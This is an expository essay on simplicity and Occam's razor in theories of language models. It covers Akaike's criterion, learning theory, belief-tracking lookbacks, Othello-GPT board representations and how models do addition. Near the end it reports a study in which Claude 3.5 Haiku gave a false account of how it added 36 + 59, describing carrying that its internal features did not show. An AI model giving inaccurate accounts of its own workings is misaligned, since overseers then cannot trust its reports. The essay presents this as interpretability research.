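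Akaike's result assumes that the new stories are like the old ones, so a good AIC on standard stories does not support predictions about altered ones. It also assumes that there are many results for each parameter and that at least one version of the hypothesis is close to the truth. The calculation above treats the 300 answers as independent. If the researchers wrote ten stories of each type in five wordings each, a model that answers all five wordings of a story alike has given them only ten independent results of that type instead of fifty.

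The penalty also covers only the parameters that the researchers count. Six types of story can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and researchers who choose the best division after seeing the scores have used some flexibility that k = 2 does not include. In the example, the researchers knew which stories they had altered before they scored any answers, so the two-rate hypothesis was not an accommodation.

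Sober distinguishes this justification from the idea that simpler theories are more probable to begin with, which he finds unconvincing. Akaike's theorem gives a reason to favor simplicity without relying on that idea, because the penalty for adjustable parameters follows from the goal of predicting new data.

### A defense from learning theory

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical theory of how programs learn from examples, provides a different defense of simplicity. The philosopher Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that it gives researchers a reason to prefer a simple *class* of hypotheses, but not a simple individual hypothesis.

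The theory measures how many patterns a class of rules could fit by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose a class contains the rule "answer yes if the number is above t" for every value of t. Some rule in the class can give either answer for any single number, but no rule answers yes for the smaller of two different numbers and no for the larger. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1.

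Suppose a program picks the rule in a class that makes the fewest errors on n training examples. The theory then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the rule's error rate on new examples will be within ε of the best in the class, provided that n is at least

C × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

Here d is the VC dimension and C is a constant. A simpler class, with a lower d, needs fewer examples for the same guarantee. Halving ε takes four times as many examples.

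This guarantee is relative to the class. If every rule in the class is bad, the program will reliably find one that is nearly the best in the class but still bad. Sterkenburg therefore qualifies the defense of simplicity. Researchers should make the class as simple as their prior knowledge allows, but not so simple that it leaves out every good rule.

The VC dimension also differs from a count of parameters. It is infinite for a class of rules built from sine curves whose only adjustable parameter is the frequency, because the frequency can be set to fit any labeling of arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen points. A class with one parameter can thus be more flexible than a class with ten.

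The argument does not support a statement just because it is short. A small class of long, complicated rules would have the same guarantee as an equally small class of short ones. Akaike's criterion has a similar limit because it applies to families of hypotheses, such as "one shared success rate", which includes a hypothesis for each possible rate. "The model tracks beliefs" is a single claim about a mechanism, and neither argument makes it more likely to be true because it is short.

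### When complex models predict better

Simplicity has become somewhat less trusted even as a guide to prediction. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025) and concluded that scientists sometimes need more complex models. Examples include programs that predict protein shapes and others that improve climate forecasts. A correct simplifying assumption makes predictions more reliable, but a wrong one prevents the model from capturing what is really there.

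Models with more parameters than data points can predict surprisingly well. By the traditional reasoning, such a model should fit the noise in its training data and predict badly. Models with just enough parameters to fit the data exactly often do predict badly, but predictions can improve again as researchers add many more. One explanation is that a very large model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one. The AIC doesn't apply here because its derivation assumes far more data than parameters. Simplicity may still matter in a different form. Mikhail Belkin, whom Sterkenburg quotes, sees "a very pure form of Occam's razor" in the preference for smooth solutions among those that fit perfectly.

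Dubova and colleagues distinguish scientific models that have few components, such as causes or processes, from those that can fit few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and electrons, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex in the first sense and simple in the second. The AIC measures only the second kind of simplicity. A belief-tracking theory could have many components and still allow only a narrow range of answers from a language model, while a one-line theory that the model uses "some shortcut or other" could fit almost any answers.

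### Looking inside: the lookback mechanism

Researchers can look for the inner state itself in a language model, unlike in a chimpanzee. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* with three models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights.

In one of their simple stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The instructions tell the model that people form beliefs only about what they do or see, and that it should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief. The question might be what Carla believes the cup contains, or what she believes the bottle contains.

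According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers in steps:

1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the marks for the first character and the first object beside the mark for the first drink. At "coffee", it does the same with the second of each.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, it looks back for the place where the marks for the second character and the second object occur together, and retrieves the mark for the second drink.
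4. It uses that mark to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee".

They call each of these retrievals a lookback. A lookback uses attention, the operation by which a language model compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on an original story and an altered one, then copied some internal activity from the altered run into the original run. In the original story, the answer was "coffee", the second drink. The altered story put Carla and her cup first and used new drinks, so the answer was "tea", the first drink. If the activity at the end of the question holds only the mark "first drink", copying it should make the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. The model gave this answer, which is wrong in both stories, when the researchers copied activity from layers 34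 to 52. When they copied activity from after layer 56, by which time the model should have retrieved the word itself, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

The answer "beer" is strong evidence for the account, because the account predicted it and few other explanations would. If a model had linked Carla's name directly with a drink, we would not expect it to give that answer.

Further experiments added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The researchers copied activity from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which that character could not. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. Copying only the activity at the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying only the activity at the question worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, they had to copy both. One would expect this pattern if the model uses a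 matching pair of marks, one at each place, to look back from the question to the sentence about seeing.

### How far the mechanism reaches

This is much more direct evidence for an intervening variable than any experiment on chimpanzees has produced, but most of the stories test ignorance rather than false belief, because a character who has not seen a drink poured has no belief about it. Prakash and colleagues tested false-belief questions only in a preliminary experiment with another collection, BigToM. They found signs of the same procedure, but the model stored the information in different parts of its internal activity.

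The researchers also studied only stories that the models answered correctly. When the stories had three characters, three objects and three drinks, none of the three models could consistently handle the sentences about who saw whom. The researchers don't know exactly what the model retrieves when it looks back to such a sentence, but their best guess is the mark for the character who was seen.

The mechanism may also not be specific to belief. In a story that never mentioned beliefs, a model could use the same lookup to find what Carla put in the cup. Steele and colleagues tested this more directly in three models with 7 billion weights each. They gave the models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a part of the internal activity that holds the color, and changing it altered answers about reality roughly as strongly as answers about Anna's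 belief. A separate part, at the question, determines whether the model reports the belief or the fact.

They also found that the lookback is only one of two ways a belief gets into the model's internal activity. If a story states what Anna believes, the model stores the color directly. It uses the lookback only when it has to infer her belief from what she saw. Changing whom she saw reversed the answer in 99% of the stories where the model had to infer the belief, but made almost no difference where the story stated it.

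In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers report that the part of the model that selects between belief and fact also serves other purposes. They trained a procedure to find the activity that separates reality from one alternative, such as a painting, a past time or someone's belief. Changing that activity also controlled the model's answers about the other alternatives. These experiments used short, uniform sentences and small models, so a larger model could differ. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying neural networks, reports more specialized parts in other small models, with separate "belief heads" for personal beliefs and for beliefs attributed to others.

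### One inner state or a reusable lookup

As with the chimpanzees, positing one inner state shortens the theory only if that state controls several kinds of response. The lookback experiments measured only one kind, naming what a character thinks is in a container. Steele and colleagues also say that their stories do not test whether a model uses a belief to predict what someone will do. So the research establishes that these models have inner states between the story and the answer, but not that one state for Carla's belief controls everything the model would say about her.

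Researchers can test this directly in a language model, whereas Sober's proposed experiment with chimpanzees would have to rely on correlations between responses. They could change the state that makes the model answer "coffee" and then ask which drink Carla will offer a guest, what she will say is in the cup, and whether she will be surprised when she tastes it. If all the answers change together, they depend on the same state. If only the first changes, the model probably has separate procedures for the others.

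The lookback is also hard to place on a scale from simple to sophisticated mechanisms. Matching first and second marks is much simpler than anything people usually mean by understanding another mind. But it works for any pair of names and drinks in these stories, so it is a general procedure rather than a shortcut tied to particular words. The theory is fairly short too. Prakash and colleagues write it out in about thirty lines of pseudocode for the case of two characters who can't see each other. In this limited setting, a simple mechanism carries out at least part of what "it tracks beliefs" describes, so it may be a mistake to treat the two as competing explanations.

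The same methods could help explain the failures on transparent containers. Researchers could check whether a model forms the marks for seeing after reading that a bag is transparent, as it does after reading that Bob can observe Carla. If the marks are missing, and copying them in corrects the answer, then the model can track what the character knows but misses one cue to what she can see. If the marks are there and the model still answers with the label, then something else is producing the answer, and a shortcut triggered by the familiar story would be the first explanation to test.

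## Othello-GPT: how vocabulary changes the length of a theory

The length of a theory depends partly on the vocabulary available for stating it. In 2022 and 2023, two groups of researchers looked for a representation of the game board in the activity of the same small network, Othello-GPT. The first group found one, but only in a complicated form. The second group found a simple form by labeling the squares differently.

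### A network that receives only moves

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the center at the start. The players take turns placing a disc so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of their own. Every trapped disc flips to the other color. One move can change several squares, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

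Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules or the layout of the board, and its only task was to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

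The network had not just memorized games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy of the network without the games that began with one particular move. Only 0.02% of this copy's predictions were illegal, even though the test included games with that opening.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each label by multiplying each number in the activity by a weight and adding up the results, then picks the label with the highest score. These probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% to 29% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which add a layer of simple units between the activity and the scores, reduced the error to 1.7%.

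To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activity until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different color. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Those boards could not have appeared in the network's training data, so its predictions did not come from a memorized list of positions.

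### Relabeling the squares

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with at most 75.0% with "black" and "white". Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found almost the same difference in a network they had trained.

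A probe with no information about disc color could still score about 75%. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned disc colors at random would score 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5 = 76.5%.

This is because a disc's color depends on both whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is. Let T be 1 if Black is about to move, M be 1 if the disc is "mine", and W be 1 if the disc is white.

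| Black to move (T) | Disc is "mine" (M) | Disc is white (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The disc is white when exactly one of T and M is 1. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or, and no linear rule can compute it. Suppose that some rule answered "white" whenever aT + bM + d was above zero, and "black" otherwise. The two middle rows would require

a + d > 0 and b + d > 0, so a + b + 2d > 0.

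The first and last rows would require

a + b + d ≤ 0 and d ≤ 0, so a + b + 2d ≤ 0.

No values of a, b and d make both true. If the network's activity holds T and M as separate quantities, a linear probe can't recover color from them, but a nonlinear probe can, because one extra layer is enough to compute an exclusive-or. The complication that Li and colleagues found therefore came mostly from translating the network's categories into their own.

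Nanda and colleagues found other signs that the network sorts discs by player. Some of its attention heads, the parts that copy information from earlier tokens, attend only to the current player's moves, and others attend only to the opponent's.

### Grue

Neither pair of labels is logically more basic. M is also the exclusive-or of T and W, so if the network had stored color and turn separately, linear probes would have decoded color well and ownership badly.

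The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same symmetry in the 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his example the traditional illustration of how simplicity depends on language. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colors swapped. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally short and fit the evidence equally well, but they differ on the color of emeralds first examined after the date.

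The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is more complicated than "green", because people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". They would say a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before the date, or if it is bleen and nobody does before then. The table above would fit this case too, with the date in place of the turn.

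The rules of Othello are shorter when discs are labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of by color. In terms of "mine" and "yours", a move is legal if it starts a line of one or more of your discs that ends in one of mine. In terms of color, the rule has to include whose turn it is, or there must be separate rules for Black and White. To a spectator, "mine" still looks like "grue", because a disc can change from "mine" to "yours" on every move although nobody touches it. Nanda and colleagues remark that the network's labels look perfectly sensible in hindsight.

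### Length in any programming language

Computer scientists have a measure of length that depends less on vocabulary. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a given universal computer. (A computer is universal if, with the right program, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can.)

K(x) still depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose A and B are two universal languages. A programmer can write an interpreter in A, which is a program that runs programs written in B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program that prints x. The A program is longer than the B program by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same works in the other direction. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, then

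|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This is the invariance theorem. It doesn't guarantee that two languages agree on which of two strings is simpler. Suppose x is simpler than y in language A. In B, x could be longer by up to c and y could be shorter by up to c, so

K_B(y) − K_B(x) ≥ K_A(y) − K_A(x) − 2c.

The ranking is certain to stay the same in B only if the gap in A is greater than 2c. Suppose c is 200 bits, and two explanations take 300 and 340 bits in A. The gap of 40 bits is far below 2c, which is 400, so in B the first explanation might take as many as 500 bits and the second as few as 140.

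Someone can even make a theory look simple by designing a language for it. Suppose a new language extends language A so that the program "0" prints y, and "1" followed by any A program runs that program. In the new language, y has a complexity of one bit, and everything else has a complexity at most one bit higher than in A.

For very long strings, c becomes a small fraction of the total, so the Stanford Encyclopedia says that information theory can at least partly answer the charge of language relativity. This answer helps much less with theories that people state in a sentence or two, because the difference in length between two such theories may be smaller than the length of any interpreter.

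Changing "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" makes almost no difference to Kolmogorov complexity. The translation is an exclusive-or, which a program can state once and apply to all 64 squares, adding very little to its length. The change had a large effect on the probes because linear rules are not a universal language. They can't express the translation, so the invariance theorem doesn't limit how much new labels can affect them.

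### No program can compute it

No program can calculate K(x) for every string. To see why, suppose one existed. We could use it inside a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is above n.

Such a string must exist. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits, and each prints at most one string, so they can't print all of the infinitely many strings.

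The second program is the same for every n except for the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits long and n is a million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. But it prints a string that, by definition, no program of a million bits or less can print. This is a contradiction, so the program for calculating K(x) cannot exist.

Researchers can still find upper limits on K(x), because K(x) can't exceed the length of any program that prints x. But they generally can't prove that no shorter program exists. Someone who claims to have the simplest theory of a network usually has the shortest one found so far.

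### Two-part description length

A more practical method is to choose a language for hypotheses and add up two lengths:

L(H) + L(D given H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. If the hypothesis gives an outcome probability p, an efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for it, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The better a hypothesis predicts the data, the fewer bits the data take. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the hypothesis with the lowest sum of L(H) and L(D given H).

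Suppose the data record, for a series of Othello positions, whether a certain square is a legal move. One hypothesis takes 500 bits to state but is wrong for 1% of the positions. Identifying these errors takes about 0.08 bits per position, averaged over all the positions. A second hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to state and is always right.

| Positions | Rough hypothesis | Exact hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
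| 1,000 | 500 + 81 = 581 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 500 + 808 = 1,308 bits | 1,000 bits |

When there are few positions, the rough hypothesis and a list of its mistakes are together shorter than the exact hypothesis. The list grows with the number of positions, so with enough of them the exact hypothesis is shorter.

This method also penalizes adjustable parameters, but more heavily than Akaike's criterion does. For a large sample of n results, stating a parameter precisely enough to be useful takes about ½ log₂ n bits. With the 300 answers in the false-belief example, that is about 4.1 bits per parameter. Akaike's penalty is equivalent to about 1.4 bits per parameter, regardless of the number of results.

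Researchers still have to settle several things by convention: the language for hypotheses, how precisely to state each number, what counts as background knowledge, and what the data are. If the reader already knows the rules of Othello, "it follows the rules of Othello" is a very short hypothesis, but otherwise L(H) has to include the rules. For Othello-GPT, the choice of data can reverse the result.

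### A bag of heuristics

"It tracks the board" is a short theory, but it doesn't explain how the network works out the board from a list of moves. The network can't update the board after each move, as a person would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers to run in sequence.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) proposes that Othello-GPT uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The proposed mechanism is simpler than a general procedure for working out the board, but the theory describing it is much longer.

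They traced one of these rules in detail. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, a neuron (a single unit inside a layer) shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". The rule sometimes misfires because B4 or C4 is really "mine". Other rules then apparently outweigh the mistake, and the network reaches the right answer in later layers than usual.

Other neurons respond to patterns that make a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns on the board. They found 610 neurons that matched a group of patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99 over 60,000 boards. (An F1 score of 1 means the neuron is active exactly when one of its patterns is present.) Neurons in three of the middle layers covered 75.2% of all patterns at that threshold, and 90.6% at a threshold of 0.9. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6,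 counting from 0, lowered the probability of its move by about 1.5 percentage points on average. This small effect would make sense if many rules contribute to each prediction.

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network learned only the rules, but they say it might also have learned a more general algorithm.

### How long is the bag?

A long list of heuristics can have a short description. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post argued that if a short program can generate all the heuristics, they may really be a single crisp algorithm that the network runs in parallel.

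The list of 1,036 patterns has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a few lines of code could print it. Each pattern starts at a square and runs in one of eight directions, through one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. The board fits 672 such patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, including those that start from the four center squares, where nobody can ever move.

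But the network's implementation of the list is messier. Each layer has 2,048 neurons, so picking out one takes 11 bits. Even if one neuron in a layer handled each pattern, specifying which neuron goes with which pattern would take about 11,400 bits. In fact, some neurons respond to several patterns, and some patterns have no good match. The rules for updating the board also have exceptions. Much of how neurons and patterns match up probably depends on the network's random initial weights. A theory of what such training generally produces could leave out these details, though a theory of this particular network would need them.

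### Fitting a decision tree to each neuron

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether D1 is "yours" or whether the last move flipped E2. They used 6,000 games and limited each prediction to four questions.

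In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of the remaining neurons may follow rules that need more than four questions, while others may be part of a mechanism spread over many neurons.

The researchers checked the trees by replacing the activity of each neuron that had a good tree with that tree's prediction. The network still mostly predicted legal moves. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activity, its performance dropped sharply.

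A more precise test used pairs of patterns that make the same move legal, such as a diagonal and a row. For moves outside the central 16 squares, switching off the neurons linked to one pattern cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8% of the positions where only the other pattern did. The trees therefore identified neurons specialized for the right pattern. But in most cases the move kept a good part of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

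A rough calculation shows that a tree can save more bits than it takes to describe. A tree of this size has up to 15 questions, chosen from 320, and 16 predictions, so describing it takes about 250 bits if each prediction gets 8 bits. If the tree explains 70% of the variation in a neuron's activity and its errors follow a bell curve, it saves about 0.9 bits per recorded value. The savings exceed the tree's length after about 290 positions, and 6,000 games contain about 350,000.

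Which theory has the shorter total depends on the data. If the data are only the moves that the network predicts, "it works out the board and picks a legal move" covers nearly all of them. One prediction in 10,000 is illegal, and listing each exception takes only about 20 bits. A bag of heuristics would be far longer and would hardly shorten the list of exceptions. If the data also include the activity of thousands of neurons, "it tracks the board" leaves most of the values to be listed one by one, and the heuristics give the shorter total.

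The two theories are also compatible. Most of the rules that Lin and colleagues describe either help to work out the board or use it to find legal moves, so the bag may be how the network tracks the board. (Researchers have proposed bags of heuristics for arithmetic too, where it is less clear that the rules add up to anything so tidy.)

### Which vocabulary is the right one?

One answer is that the right vocabulary is the one in which interventions work. If we change what we take to be the network's record of a square, its predictions should change accordingly. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, explain why a successful probe doesn't by itself show that a network represents what the probe detects. If you throw block letters into a pond, someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't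 represent the word. On the philosophical theories they describe, a pattern of activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behavior in a way relevant to the task, and can be wrong.

Hazineh and colleagues found a one-layer network that seems to fail the second condition. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read "mine" and "yours" from its activity fairly well. But changing that information did not change the network's predictions as it should have, although it did in a four-layer network.

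"Mine" and "yours" pass the intervention test in Othello-GPT. To turn an opposing disc into one of the current player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", a fixed set of numbers, to the activity at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 per case.

Unfortunately, "black" and "white" had passed too, with 0.12 errors. This isn't surprising, because once we know whose turn it is, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing its color. If we can describe an intervention in one vocabulary, we can also describe it in the other.

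The intervention is simpler in terms of ownership than in terms of color. With ownership, the same simple addition works on every turn. With color, researchers need two opposite additions or a more elaborate search for the right change, because the direction that makes a disc black on Black's turn makes it white on White's. This comparison still relies on simplicity, but the way the network computes gives a reason for choosing the vocabulary. The network mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up, so its later layers can easily use information that a linear rule can read.

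The model also shows no sign of a second copy of the board in a different form, equally easy to read. Singh and colleagues removed the directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the activity at layer 5 and trained new linear probes on what was left. The new probes were 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three labels.

This doesn't make "mine" and "yours" the only correct vocabulary. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the last move had flipped, and changing it affected the network's predictions roughly as expected. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* describes another Othello network partly by how stable each disc is, using a method that looks for recurring features without preset labels. Nanda and colleagues write that "what constitutes a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose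 activity is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear record of distance or a linear record of squared distance. Newton's law uses the square, so the second description may suit the network better.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid choosing labels by training seven kinds of language model on Othello and looking for a linear transformation that maps one model's activity onto another's. They report that the models' features were very similar after this alignment, which suggests that the structure is not just a product of the labels in earlier probes. But all the models learned from the same kinds of games, so they could resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the board.

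Even in the best vocabulary, "it tracks the board" needs an exception for the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough late in the game. Changing the network's internal representation of the board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network seems to use both methods.

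The network's rare illegal predictions, which the short theory leaves unexplained, could provide another test. Lin and colleagues suggest that they may come from unusual positions that the heuristics handle badly. If researchers could use the rules they have already found to predict which positions lead to these mistakes, the longer theory would have an explanatory advantage over the shorter one.

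## Addition in language models: many simple rules

Children learn a procedure for addition that takes only a few lines to state. Write one number under the other and begin with the right-hand column. Add the two digits, write down the last digit of the result, and carry a 1 to the next column if the result is ten or more. If a and b are the digits in a column and c is the carry into it, then

digit written = (a + b + c) mod 10, and next carry = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 10, otherwise 0,

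where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. Anyone who also knows the 100 sums of two single digits can add whole numbers of any length this way.

One very short theory is that a language model that adds correctly has learned the carrying procedure. Correct answers can't rule this out, because every correct method of adding gives the same answers. To find out which method a model uses, researchers have to study its mistakes and its internal activity. Three groups have done so, and each describes something other than carrying.

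Networks trained only on addition can learn to do it exactly. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) found that a one-layer network handled the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions, though it did badly on one rare kind of sum. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reported a fully verified network that adds correctly, including in the rare cases. But a general language model learns addition as a by-product of predicting text. It also often reads a number like 226 as a single token, so it would have to separate the digits before it could carry.

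### Rules in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the openly available models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They tested problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and any of the four basic operations. To find which parts of a model affected its answer, they ran it on one problem while copying in some of its activations from another. A few attention heads carried the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and late layers computed the answer. *All for One* (2025) likewise reports that models do mental arithmetic at the last token, using information transferred from the other tokens.

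In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of these layers, roughly 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Many plots of a neuron's activity for every pair of numbers showed a recognizable rule. One neuron was active in subtraction problems when the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the model's scores for those answers. Others responded to a remainder, to a digit in a certain place, or to two equal numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons (3,200 per operation) to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most.

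Each rule adds a little to the scores of many answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. No single rule determines the answer. Suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68: the result is between 150 and 180, it ends in 8, and it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only the first rule comes from the study. It supports 31 answers. The second rule also supports three of those (158, 168 and 178), but only 158 fits all three rules.

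Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, presumably because other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, they instead chose neurons according to which rules applied to each problem. Switching off 25 of these per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number at random reduced it much less. These results are good evidence that the model uses the rules to add, since the researchers could tell from the problem alone which neurons it would need.

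The account explains mistakes less well. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so the failures don't seem to come from too few rules applying. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed problems, which suggests why the model sometimes fails but not which wrong answer it will give.

### Numbers on circles

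Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how a model represents a number. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

In all three, the activity for a number a fitted a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

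Each value of T, called a period, defines a circle that the numbers go around once every T steps. On the circle with period 10, 6, 16 and 26 are at the same point. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalized helix.

Adding on a circle means adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°, and the sum is 342°, the position of 95. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, so they are distinguished by their positions on the straight line.

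To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activity at that number with the helix values for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Copying in the real activity for the right number raised it by 8.34, and a standard statistical summary with nine quantities, the same number as the helix, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

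In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know exactly how the network combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

but they could not isolate this calculation.

A straight line alone would be a simpler representation, but it is too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's activity for the numbers up to 99. Adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Neighboring numbers are too close together on the line to tell apart reliably, but on the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart.

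### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The third account concerns a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", units that are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They traced which features influenced which on a single problem, then altered those features in the original model to check the result. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths:

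1. One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gives "near 92".
2. The other path works out the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and gives "ends in 5".
3. The two results together favor 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The model doesn't carry a 1 in this process. If the first path added only the tens digits, 3 and 5, the model would need a carry to choose between 85 and 95. With an estimate of 92, it can choose 95 because 95 is closer. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4 and the answer will still be right, but an estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, making the answer ten too low.

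The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the same features as before were active while it produced the answer, so this report was false. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence that it used the carry procedure, even when its answer is right.

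The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The two paths may also be a small part of how the model computes this sum.

### Why the shortest theory fails

| Account | Rules needed | Behavior covered | Errors predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry procedure | One repeated step and 100 one-digit sums | Whole numbers of any length | None, or errors where a carry is needed |
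| Bag of heuristics | Up to 3,200 neurons per operation in Llama3-8B | Four operations on numbers up to 300 | Failures where the right answer gets too little support |
| Helix | Four circles and a line, plus an unknown way of combining them | Sums of numbers up to 99 in three models | Answers that are wrong by ten |
| Parallel paths | A table of last digits and an unknown number of rough sums | 36 + 59 and similar problems in one model | Right last digit, but wrong by ten |

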